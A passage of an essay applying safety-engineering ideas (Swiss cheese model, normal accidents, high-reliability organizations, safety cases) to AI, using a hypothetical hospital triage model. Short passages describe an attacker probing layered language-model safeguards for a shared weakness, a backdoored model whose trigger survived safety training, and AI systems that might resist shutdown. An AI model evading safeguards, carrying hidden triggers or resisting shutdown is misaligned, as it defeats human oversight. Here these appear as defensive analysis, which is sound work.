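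The agenda describes latent conditions, although its Swiss cheese drawing leaves them out. The introduction warns that competitive pressure, new kinds of complexity and a late start on safety research may lead to "deep design flaws". Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the aircraft had unsafe design choices because Boeing wanted to keep pace with competitors. Such choices are almost exactly what Reason meant by latent conditions, but the agenda doesn't connect them to the Swiss cheese model. Under systemic safety, it also says that reliable systems will not ensure safety if the institutions in charge make poor decisions. It proposes machine learning tools, such as software that helps leaders make forecasts, rather than changes to the institutions. The bibliography has 210 entries, including Leveson's *Engineering a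 Safer World*, but nothing by Reason.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the slices as safety measures, which is closer to Reason's original model. It calls the model a "safe design principle" in which diverse measures are layered so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another. This correctly describes defence in depth, but under the name of Reason's model. The description is part of a discussion of how organizations can make AI more dangerous, so the overview does deal with managers' decisions, but it uses the model to arrange safeguards and not to trace a hole back to the decision that made it.

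The Swiss cheese model and defence in depth soon shared a name. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recommends several independent and overlapping layers and calls this the "Swiss Cheese model of defence in depth". Confusing the two does little harm to a developer who only wants to know whether to add another safeguard. It matters more after an accident, when an investigator who thinks of the model as a design principle may recommend another safeguard without asking why the existing ones failed.

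### When layers fail together

Suppose the hospital has three checks for urgent patients: the model's ranking, the nurse's reading of the screen, and an alarm that searches each record for dangerous values. Each check misses 10% of urgent patients. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of them, or 0.1%.

But all three checks depend on the patient's record. Suppose that a tenth of each check's misses happen because the record has not arrived, and that a missing record defeats all three checks at once. This affects 1% of urgent patients. The checks still miss another 9% each for unrelated reasons. If p is the probability that a layer fails, β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, and n is the number of layers, then the probability that every layer fails is approximately:

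P ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ = 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

About 1.07% of urgent patients now get past all three checks, more than ten times as many as before, although no single check has become worse. Adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps:

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
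| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

A mediocre safeguard that fails independently of the others can reduce risk much more than a good one that tends to fail in the same cases they do. If the hospital bought a second alarm that reads the same records and also misses 10% of urgent patients, the overall miss rate would fall from 1.07% to 1.01%. If it instead asked a volunteer to walk around the waiting room and talk to people, the rate would fall to about 0.32%, even if she missed 30% of urgent patients, as long as her misses were unrelated to the records and the other checks.

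Safety layers around a language model may fail for the same reason. A developer might filter what users type, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and have a second model check the answers. If all three were built from the same base model or trained on the same examples, a kind of request missing from those examples could get past every layer. Multiplying the three failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that all three fail together. The calculation also assumes that requests arrive at random, but an attacker can keep trying until they find the shared weakness.

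*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is about shared failures. It compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. In the intermediate case shown in the table, only a tenth of the failures share a cause, and the ten techniques together are about as good as the single one.

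Dung and Mai examined whether seven alignment techniques share failure modes. The techniques included training a model on people's ratings of its answers, having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and altering a model's internal representations. Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the seven failure modes considered, though with notable variation between techniques.

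One of these failure modes is that developers may be unwilling or unable to bear a "safety tax", meaning whatever they must give up to make a system safe, which is often performance. Dung and Mai give the example of building only AI as capable as that of 2010, which would be safe but which hardly anyone would accept. In Reason's terms, a company's reluctance to bear the tax is a latent condition, because it comes from decisions by senior managers and can weaken many layers at once. Dung and Mai identified this failure mode by analysing common causes, which suggests that latent conditions, though missing from the Swiss cheese drawing, are the part of Reason's model that best explains why holes line up.

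The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai did not measure how often any two techniques fail together. They cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others that comes close to a practical example. The researchers used a model with a "backdoor", which made it misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard training techniques, including training on deliberately difficult inputs, did not remove the backdoor, even in combination.

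Developers also can't always add another layer of defence. Dung and Mai note that some techniques fit easily into the usual way of training a language model, where alignment comes after the model has acquired most of its abilities. Debate assumes that the two happen together, so it may be difficult to combine with the others. They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve in case, for example, new systems start to resist being shut down.

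### A chain of events with holes?

Leveson regards the Swiss cheese model as little more than the domino model with barriers added. In a 2011 passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she says it assumes that the barriers are independent and that the holes line up partly at random. She adds that it treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event and ignores underlying causes other than a lack of barriers. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* likewise classes the Swiss cheese and domino models as chain-of-events models. Kroll and colleagues include the Swiss cheese model among the older models that safety science has moved beyond, and say it assumes failure is random.

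Larouzee and Le Coze correctly reply that Leveson has misread the drawing, because the final event is the accident and the unsafe act is only one of its causes. The charge that Reason ignored underlying causes is also hard to maintain, since his 2000 article devotes several paragraphs to them. But the charge fairly describes the drawing, which is what most people know.

Reason wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to fall into recurring patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. He also did not say that the layers are independent, and a latent condition such as understaffing could weaken several of them. But he did not explain what makes the holes move, so readers have assumed that they move by chance. Even Perneger, who was sympathetic to the model, described the holes as opening and closing "at random".

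The objection that the model is linear is stronger. An arrow through a row of slices can't show feedback, such as rankings that change the records a vendor uses to train its next model. In 1995, Reason published a version with arrows in both directions and described an accident as a "loss of control" over risks, much as Leveson might, but Larouzee and Le Coze know of nobody who used it afterwards. They still regard the model as systemic because it includes senior managers, but it doesn't show how those managers' decisions and the consequences affect each other.

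Other critics find the model too vague. It doesn't specify what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace, so investigators have to decide for themselves. Reason largely agreed. He and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that no experiment could refute the model, and that he had never intended it as that kind of scientific model. Much the same is true of STAMP, but analysts can apply STAMP through STPA, while the Swiss cheese model has no procedure of its own. Reason had worked on a procedure called Tripod in a Shell-funded project, which uses a list of general failure types as indicators of trouble.

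Reason also worried about how far investigators would take his ideas. In 1997, before he published the cheese drawing, he wrote that the search for causes remote in time and place from an accident "may have swung too far". Other authors later warned that searching for remote causes can turn into a witch-hunt against managers when the main cause was an ordinary mistake.

### Does the picture communicate?

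Defenders of the Swiss cheese model usually say that Reason meant it as a means of communication, not a method of analysis. Larouzee and Le Coze argue that engineers, managers and regulators can all understand the drawing, and that it helped shift attention from individuals to organizations. Reason said that practical usefulness mattered more to him than finding the one correct view of accidents.

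Perneger tested whether people understand the Swiss cheese drawing in the same way. In 2004 and 2005 he gave a questionnaire to people at a healthcare conference and online, and analyzed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model well. They saw the drawing without its labels and chose from several interpretations of each part. On average they judged 15.3 of 23 statements correctly, compared with the 11.5 expected from guessing.

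Most respondents understood that a slice represents a barrier, but only 48% identified the arrow as the path from a hazard to patient harm, and only 31% recognized an active error as one of the holes. When asked how to make healthcare safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice. Both answers are correct, and respondents could choose both.

The study has weaknesses: its participants volunteered, Perneger decided which answers were correct, and nobody had validated the questionnaire. People might also have done better with the labels visible. Still, the results count against the claim that everybody who uses the drawing means the same thing by it. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that a picture can help people work together even if they interpret it differently. This is plausible when a team is planning safeguards, since most people will at least understand that one safeguard is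 not enough, but it is less reassuring when the team has to decide which hole to fix.

AI safety authors have mostly used the Swiss cheese model to convey that simple message, and it works well for this purpose. Perneger's respondents thought first of plugging holes, while the AI documents recommend adding layers. Neither is the same as correcting the underlying conditions that lead to failures.

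### Checking whether layers are independent

By 2025, layered protection had become a standard recommendation. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind cites defence in depth in its plans to prevent misuse, and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) again recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers" and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infection though none is perfect. It says some layers should lie outside the model, such as controls on training data. It also warns that the approach is aimed at accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and will not generally be enough for more complex systemic risks.

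The infection example shows that layers can be independent in one respect and share a cause of failure in another, so any claim that they are independent needs checking. Vaccines and masks work by different physical means, so a new variant that evades a vaccine may not get through a mask any more easily. But someone who distrusts the health authorities may refuse both.

There is little evidence that anyone tests whether safeguards share failure modes. Dung and Mai wrote in October 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had specifically studied which AI safety techniques share them. The 2023 overview's advice to use "diverse" measures is reasonable, since two safeguards of different kinds are less likely to have the same flaw. But people can disagree about whether two safeguards are different enough, and a developer can check directly whether they share a flaw.

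To check whether two layers are independent, testers would collect the cases that get past the first and count how many also get past the second. If the layers are independent, the second should fail on these cases about as often as on any others. In the hospital example, each check misses 10% of urgent patients overall. But the nurse would miss 18% of those whom the model ranks too low, and the alarm would miss 59% of those whom both the model and the nurse had missed. A hospital that tested each check separately would see only the three 10% error rates.

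Such a test covers only the cases that testers think to include. If they use only complete records, the three checks will look independent because the common cause of failure never occurs. Dung and Mai accept that it is inherently uncertain whether techniques will fail together in new circumstances. Looking for latent conditions can help, because a tester who asks what all three checks rely on may think of the missing record before a patient arrives without one.

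## Normal accidents, high-reliability organisations and safety culture

Writers on AI have borrowed from two schools of research on accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems will have a serious accident sooner or later, however carefully people run them, and that society should give up the worst of them. He also argued that a new safeguard can create a danger of its own, because it is one more part that may affect the others in unexpected ways. Other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organizations that ran dangerous technology with hardly any accidents.

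### Complex interactions and tight coupling

Perrow placed systems on two scales. Interactions are linear when each step leads to the next in a way operators can see and expect. They are complex when parts affect each other along paths nobody planned, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. The other scale is coupling. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, quotes Perrow's definition of tight coupling, which is that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". Perrow's own examples cover all four combinations:

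| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities, military expeditions |

Universities and nuclear reactors are both complex, but a reactor can't tolerate the kind of delay a university can when a professor falls ill and someone else teaches the class the next week. At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and two closed valves kept the backup pumps from delivering any. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was manageable alone, but together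 they caused part of the core to melt before anyone understood what was happening.

Perrow used the term "normal accident", or "system accident", for an accident in which several failures interact in a way the operators cannot comprehend at the time. He called these accidents normal because they are to be expected from the kind of system in which they occur, not because they are frequent.

His definition of an accident also differs from Leveson's definition of a loss. The website OODA Loop quotes him as defining an accident as substantial damage to a defined system that disrupts its output. The ruined reactor clearly qualifies, even though the escaped radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. A patient's death in the hypothetical hospital's waiting room might not qualify, because the emergency department keeps working.

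Perrow concluded that society should redesign some technologies and abandon those, such as nuclear power, whose risks he thought outweighed their benefits. He did not think every disaster was a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he later attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion to serious failures by managers that the technology had not made inevitable. Some AI authors have missed this, including Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), who present Chernobyl as a confirmation of his theory in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*

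### Organizations with few accidents

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators wanted to know how some organizations avoid the accidents Perrow expected. They studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, and called the successful ones high-reliability organizations. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarized the findings as five habits, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes for AI researchers:

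- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff study near misses and report every mistake. They take a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** The organization employs people with different training, so that it hears more than one explanation of anything odd.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows what the system is doing and checks whether the known inputs explain it.
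- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practice improvising responses to surprises.
- **Under-specification of structures.** Anyone can raise an alarm and halt work, and decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise.

These habits make up much of what people call safety culture, the shared priorities and routines that determine how an organization treats danger. In the hospital, a nurse with the first habit would report that ambulance patients keep appearing at the bottom of the queue, even if none had come to harm. Someone with the third habit would check the records for an explanation and might find the blank fields.

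*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, cites the US Navy's nuclear carriers and submarines as evidence that organisations can run complex technology very safely. This evidence has the opposite bias to a collection of disasters, because the researchers looked for organisations with good records. Their studies therefore can't show how many other organisations had the same habits and still had accidents.

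### Where the two schools disagree

The two schools largely agree about which systems are dangerous, but not about whether a good organization can make up for the danger. Much of the dispute concerns who makes decisions. Systems with complex interactions need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need an immediate response that somebody has worked out in advance and everybody follows. Perrow thought an organization could not be both decentralized and centralized. The high-reliability researchers replied that it could, if it centralized its goals and training but left decisions to the people doing the work.

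High-reliability researchers count redundancy among the traits of a safe organization, whereas Perrow warned that backups and alarms add complexity. Maas agrees with Perrow, and notes that automatic safeguards can fail unnoticed and that people who trust them may take more risks.

Part of the disagreement is about time. Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt by Shrivastava and two colleagues in 2009 to reconcile the schools, which pointed out that an accident can be inevitable in theory and still be unlikely during the life of the system. If each system has a probability p of an accident in any year, and accidents are independent, the chance of at least one among n systems in t years is:

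P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If a plant has a 0.001 probability of an accident each year, it has about a 3% chance of an accident in 30 years and a 63% chance in 1,000 years. Perrow could therefore be right to expect an accident within 1,000 years, even if the plant's managers are right not to expect one within 30.

This reconciliation works less well for software. If 1,000 hospitals use a triage model with the same p, the chance of at least one accident in the first year is 63%. The hospitals also run copies of one model, so their accidents would not be independent, and several might have the same accident in the same month.

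Shrivastava and colleagues also used "practical drift", an idea from Scott Snook's study of a friendly fire incident. Staff gradually depart from written procedures because their own ways are quicker, and each group comes to work separately. When an emergency forces the groups to depend on each other again, they are not ready. On this account, high-reliability theory describes the organisation before it has drifted far, and Perrow's theory describes what may happen afterwards.

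The account is plausible, but it makes both theories harder to test. Admirers of a high-reliability organisation that has an accident can say it had already stopped being one, while Perrow's followers can say that a complex, tightly coupled system with no accidents has not run for long enough.

### From weapons to AI in general

People who studied autonomous weapons were already using Perrow's ideas in 2016. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) asked how much harm a weapon could do between starting to behave wrongly and being corrected by a person. If a person must approve each attack, that time is short. If nobody supervises the weapon, it might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type might do so at the same time. In Perrow's terms, the approval step provides slack, and removing it makes the system more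 tightly coupled.

Scharre counted any behavior the operator did not intend as a failure, so his analysis covers a machine that correctly follows bad instructions. He concluded that better design, testing and training could reduce the risk of normal accidents but never eliminate it. He asked militaries to weigh that risk against the usefulness of autonomous weapons, but did not call for abandoning them. He preferred to combine people and machines where possible.

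Maas extended the argument to AI in general. He claimed that emerging AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions: they are complex because their workings are opaque, and tightly coupled because they act fast and within networks. He argued that many applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. He added that people may not recognise a near miss by an opaque system, which would deprive them of the warnings that high-reliability organisations learn from. Deadlines, secrecy and competition make these problems worse.

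Maas allowed that the risks may be manageable where people act slowly on a model's output, as in criminal sentencing, or where everyone involved has an interest in safety, as in healthcare. The triage model seems to qualify on both grounds, because a nurse stands between the ranking and the patient. But he also warned that people come to approve a machine's suggestions out of habit, and a nurse who does this no longer provides much slack. He advised reducing coupling or opacity wherever possible, using a variety of systems so that they don't all fail together, and sharing incident reports. He did not score any system, and left later researchers to work out which sectors are most at risk.

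Maas is too quick to infer complexity from opacity. Perrow's concept of complexity includes the operators' inability to understand the system, so a model's opacity is relevant. But a model that gives one number to one person has few ways to interact with anything else, even if nobody understands how it works. Bianchi and colleagues similarly cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model, as a sign of complexity, but an analyst can infer very little from that number about how the model might affect a hospital's staffing or next month's records.

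Bianchi and colleagues were more cautious about coupling. They put "Current AI" and "Future AI Models" on Perrow's chart and wrote that current models were not tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected coupling to tighten, for instance if a carmaker linked a language model to the brakes and steering. A screen asking the driver to confirm each operation would loosen it.

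They also added two properties to Perrow's two: availability, because almost anyone can obtain a model, and incompleteness, because models work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Here they drew on Maas, Dietterich and a 2021 workshop paper by A. Chan, *Loss of Control*. They credited Chan with the point that models can have undesired consequences when real data differ from their training data.

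Bianchi and colleagues reject Perrow's most controversial conclusion, that some technologies should be abandoned. They write that "abandoning AI is not an option", because hopes for a better future usually depend on it. This does not answer Perrow, who wanted to compare the risks and benefits of each technology. A hospital could abandon automatic triage and keep software that reads X-rays. Bianchi and colleagues also consider current AI unlikely to cause death, although they had just described an applicant in India who starved after an automated system denied them food rations.

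*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* draws a different lesson from Perrow, that because accidents are hard to avoid in complex systems, organizations should concentrate on stopping them from growing into catastrophes. It adds that people understand nuclear reactors fairly well, whereas nobody has complete technical knowledge of deep learning systems, and severe flaws can take years to discover. Limiting accidents this way is sensible, but tight coupling makes them hard to contain once they have begun.

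### Reliable organizations for AI

Dietterich came closer than the others to Perrow's rejection of some technologies, although he started from high-reliability theory. He argued that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot become highly reliable. In his example, police in South Wales used face recognition in 15 deployments at public events. They found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could handle this if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to do either.

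Asking whether people will have time to deal with a system's mistakes is a better test than asking whether the software is accurate, because the same error rate may be tolerable in one setting and deadly in another. It also gives buyers a way to check for the coupling Perrow warned about.

His other proposals are for engineers to build AI systems that watch for anomalies and near misses, combine diverse models, and send each problem to a person with the right expertise. He also wanted these systems to monitor the human team and halt operations if they detected complacency or overconfidence. Perrow would probably have objected that such a monitor is another component that can misjudge a situation. Halting may also be unsafe, since an emergency department can't stop taking patients just because its staff seem overconfident.

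Dietterich explained the habits of high-reliability organizations well but did not examine an organization that uses AI. He reported, citing Scharre's later book *Army of None* (2018), that the US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. Scharre had by then concluded that any organization using autonomous weapons would need to be highly reliable, so he drew on both normal accident theory and high-reliability research.

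### Scores for a vacuum cleaner and a chatbot

Williams and Yampolskiy did score real AI systems. They adapted Perrow's chart into a table that converts coupling and interactions into a grade for the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

"Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures: A Practical Guide" (2021) grades each thing an AI could affect separately. For a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, its movement received a medium grade and the cleanliness of the floor a low one. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users manipulated into producing hate speech, received the worst grade, "catastrophic". HAL, the spaceship computer that kills members of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, received no grade worse than "high".

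The table rates how prone a system is to accidents, not how bad they would be, so the grades are less absurd than they look. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated damage separately and rated Tay's as low. But Tay is a poor example of a normal accident, since people set out to corrupt it. The damage estimates also have problems. Williams and Yampolskiy put the worst a Roomba could do at about $200, but their footnote describes a similar robot that became so tangled in a sleeping woman's hair that paramedics had to free her.

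For any system graded medium or higher, they advise reducing complexity around the AI and adding centralized control. Earlier in the same paper, they say that centralization increases coupling. If so, following the advice could make a system less complex but more tightly coupled. Their specific recommendation for Tay avoids this problem, because having a person check each message before it went out would have slowed the system down and so loosened the coupling.

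### The hospital before and after automatic retraining

The same table can show what happens if the hospital's vendor automates the monthly retraining. The rankings already influence the records that train the next version, so the interactions are complex from the start. Automation changes how much slack there is in this loop:

| Arrangement | Coupling | Interactions | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's staff release each version, and the hospital tests it first | Low | Complex | Medium |
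| Software installs a new version each month without review | Medium | Complex | High |
| Software retrains and installs a new version every night | High | Complex | Catastrophic |

When monthly versions are installed automatically, nobody has a chance to notice that the April version ranks chest pain lower than the March version did. A mistake in a nightly update could influence several later versions before anyone investigated the first bad outcome. These grades of coupling apply only to the retraining loop. The queue is no more tightly coupled than before, because the nurse can still move patients.

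Another analyst might call the interactions moderate, which would lower every grade by one step. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the difference between linear and complex interactions is subjective, because what baffles a beginner may be obvious to an experienced operator. They used coarse categories because finer ones would probably be arbitrary. The hospital can therefore trust the direction of the change more than any single grade. A low grade also doesn't mean the system is safe, since the man with internal bleeding waited too long before anyone automated the retraining.

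### Failures that never happened

Leveson and colleagues have argued that both normal accident theory and high-reliability research confuse reliability with safety. Perrow's normal accidents start with several failures that combine unexpectedly, but nothing failed on the Mars lander or when the triage model placed the man eleventh. High-reliability researchers face a similar objection, because an organization can reliably carry out a bad requirement. The hospital could keep its server running, drill its nurses and apply every ranking consistently while the screen still hid the blank fields.

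The objection applies more to the schools' definitions than to their advice. Perrow was mainly interested in how parts interact. Kroll and colleagues cite him alongside Leveson as if the two agreed, and complain that people who work on AI routinely ignore the possibility of accidents in which no component fails. High-reliability organisations also make a habit of looking for dangers that nobody has seen before, though staff who look only for departures from procedure will miss a dangerous procedure.

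The theories are also limited in how much of a system's life they cover. *Machine Failing* argues that applications of both theories to software-intensive military systems are limited in scope, and it examines how flaws in acquiring and developing software contribute to accidents. In the hospital, an observer who studied only the nurses at work might never learn that someone at the vendor had decided how the model should treat a blank field.

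### Three Mile Island again in 2026

After a series of AI incidents in 2026, commentators returned to Three Mile Island but did not always share Perrow's conclusion. The L.A. Times opinion article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) recommends the nuclear industry's own response to the accident. Companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each firm inspect the others and share what they learn. The writer, who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable. He also points out that companies in other industries regulate themselves partly because they fear stricter government rules, and he doubts that AI companies have much reason to fear them.

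*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites Perrow directly when discussing how organizations can produce dangerous outcomes without malice or a misaligned model. It cautions that anyone who applies his theory to a particular AI deployment must explain the relevant interactions. Placing the deployment on Perrow's chart or listing good habits does not explain them. The analysts who carried out the hospital STPA had already begun to do so when they traced how retraining could mislead a nurse.

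## Safety cases

A safety case is an argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, made by the people responsible for the system. In the hypothetical hospital, the analysts who ran STPA produced a list of constraints, but somebody still has to decide whether the emergency department should use the triage model. A safety case can support that decision.

British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The operator argues that the platform is safe, and a regulator examines the argument. Chris Hobbs writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that railway engineers have also written safety cases for many years. The ISO 26262 standard requires one for road vehicles.

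### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, describe three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system, for example that urgent patients do not wait too long. Smaller claims can support it, and a claim given without support is an assumption. Evidence can come from the design, the development process, past experience, tests or mathematical analysis. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

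*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition in which a safety case must show that a system is safe for one specified use, under the conditions in which people will operate it. A safety case for one hospital therefore provides little evidence that the same system is safe in another where nurses work differently.

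A test report supplies evidence for a safety case but doesn't settle whether the result is good enough. If a triage model ranks 98% of urgent patients high enough, someone still has to argue that 98% is acceptable and that the tested patients resemble those the model will rank in use. A regulator decides whether to grant a certificate, and that decision may depend on whether it finds the safety case satisfactory.

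Hazard analysis comes much earlier than the safety case. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the traditional engineering of critical systems into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyze the hazards, write safety requirements, check that the requirements cover every hazard, specify how the system will work, and verify that what they built meets the requirements. The safety case is the eighth step, in which they argue that the other seven were good enough.

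Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification. They trace the accidents to failures in checking the requirements against the hazards, and sometimes to earlier steps or to the organization. Excellent test results therefore don't make up for a hazard that a safety case overlooks. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

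### A short case for the hospital

Suppose that under the hospital's old paper form, 0.5% of urgent patients waited longer than was safe, and the managers want the new system to do no worse. A short safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | This emergency department, the April version of the model, a trained nurse always on duty, and a screen that marks blank fields |
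| Main claim | No more than 0.5% of urgent patients wait longer than is safe |
| Argument | A patient waits too long only if the model ranks the patient too low and the nurse does not correct the ranking |
| Claim 1 | The model ranks no more than 2% of urgent patients too low |
| Evidence for claim 1 | In a test on 5,000 urgent patients from this hospital, the model ranked 80 too low |
| Claim 2 | Nurses correct at least three quarters of these low rankings |
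| Evidence for claim 2 | In an exercise, nurses corrected 45 of 50 low rankings |

If both claims are true, the share of urgent patients who wait too long is at most 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5%. Claim 2 concerns only the patients the model ranks too low, so the calculation does not assume that the model's and the nurses' mistakes are independent.

The weakest step is the one from the exercise to claim 2, mainly because the nurses knew they were being tested and so were looking for mistakes. On a real night, the model ranks only about one urgent patient in 50 too low, and a nurse who has seen weeks of sensible rankings may have stopped checking. The small sample matters less. With 5 misses in 50, the true miss rate in such exercises could plausibly be as high as 22%, but the claim allows 25%.

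Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a "measured" claim from a "useful" one. In a hospital's safety case, the measured claim is that nurses corrected 45 of 50 rankings in an exercise, and the useful claim is that they correct most low rankings on duty. A safety case needs a reason to believe that the first claim supports the second, and the hospital has none.

The hospital could get better evidence by asking a doctor to review a month of real queues. If the model had ranked 60 urgent patients too low and the nurses had corrected only 40, their miss rate would be one in three. Up to 0.67% of urgent patients might then wait too long, and the safety case would no longer support its main claim.

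The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that patients whom the model ranks correctly see a doctor in time. This is false on nights when the department has too few doctors. The hospital will also have to repeat the test behind claim 1 when the vendor releases the May version.

### Arguments for learned components

Assurance researchers, who study how to justify confidence in a system, had considered AI long before the current wave of machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby cite two of their own papers from 1988. Bloomfield and a co-author wrote about licensing "intelligent software" in a paper presented to the nuclear industry. Rushby wrote about quality measures for AI software in a paper that NASA also published.

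*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) set out the structure of an assurance case, a broader term than "safety case" that also covers properties such as security. The paper cited Varshney's first paper on engineering safety. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) wrote that the field had no consensus on how to demonstrate the performance of learned components that interpret a car's surroundings.

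*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveyed methods for producing evidence at each stage of developing and using a model. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) used claims, arguments and evidence to look for gaps in the assurance of autonomous systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) contains 135 pages of templates that the London consultancy Adelard produced for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

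The most detailed procedure came from the University of York. AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues published in February 2021, has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Safety engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into terms that developers can build and test. For instance, a component that must identify pedestrians in their correct positions has to draw a box around each one, no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
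3. **Data management.** Developers define what data they need, collect the data, and check them against those needs.
4. **Model learning.** They train the model and test it during development.
5. **Model verification.** They check the model against its safety requirements.
6. **Model deployment.** They install the model in the larger system and test the two together.

At the end of each stage, developers fill in a reusable argument template with their own evidence. They may also have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if verification shows that a model misses pedestrians in some conditions, they might need new data or find that a requirement was wrong.

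*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. The method requires 34 items of safety evidence, so it takes far more work than the hospital's table. Unlike many of the AI safety authors who mentioned safety engineering, assurance researchers were using safety cases to analyze particular learned systems before the first frontier safety frameworks appeared.

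AMLAS would have helped the hospital in some ways. Its first stage would have required the vendor to describe the environment in which the model would work. If someone had noticed that ambulance patients often arrive before their records, the description would have included this. Hawkins and colleagues also tell engineers to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, when they rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes.

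But AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its argument includes an explicit assumption that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, which Hawkins and colleagues leave to be justified in the safety case for the whole system. If the hospital's hazard analysis had missed the late records, the vendor could complete every stage and still have an unsafe product. The guidance also uses a simplified linear chain, starting from a machine learning failure, to illustrate the link between a model and a hazard. Leveson would object that harm can arise when nothing has failed, which is a good reason to do the system's hazard analysis by another method first.

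### Few mentions in AI safety writing before 2024

AI safety authors rarely discussed safety cases in this period. MIRI had cited Rushby's work on them in a parenthesis in 2014. The fullest treatment was an appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage and 58 colleagues, including people from OpenAI, Google and several universities. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for outsiders to check against evidence. They said claim-based approaches in engineering had inspired them, and cited the 2019 article by Bloomfield, Khlaaf and others.

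"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) correctly explains claims, arguments and evidence in an appendix. Its main text states that assessors of safety-critical systems usually judge evidence from audit trails (logs of how people built and ran a system) within a larger assurance case. But none of its ten recommendations is for AI developers to write an assurance case. They include third-party audits, rewards for finding flaws, and shared incident reports. Each could produce evidence, but developers would still need an argument connecting that evidence to a conclusion about safety.

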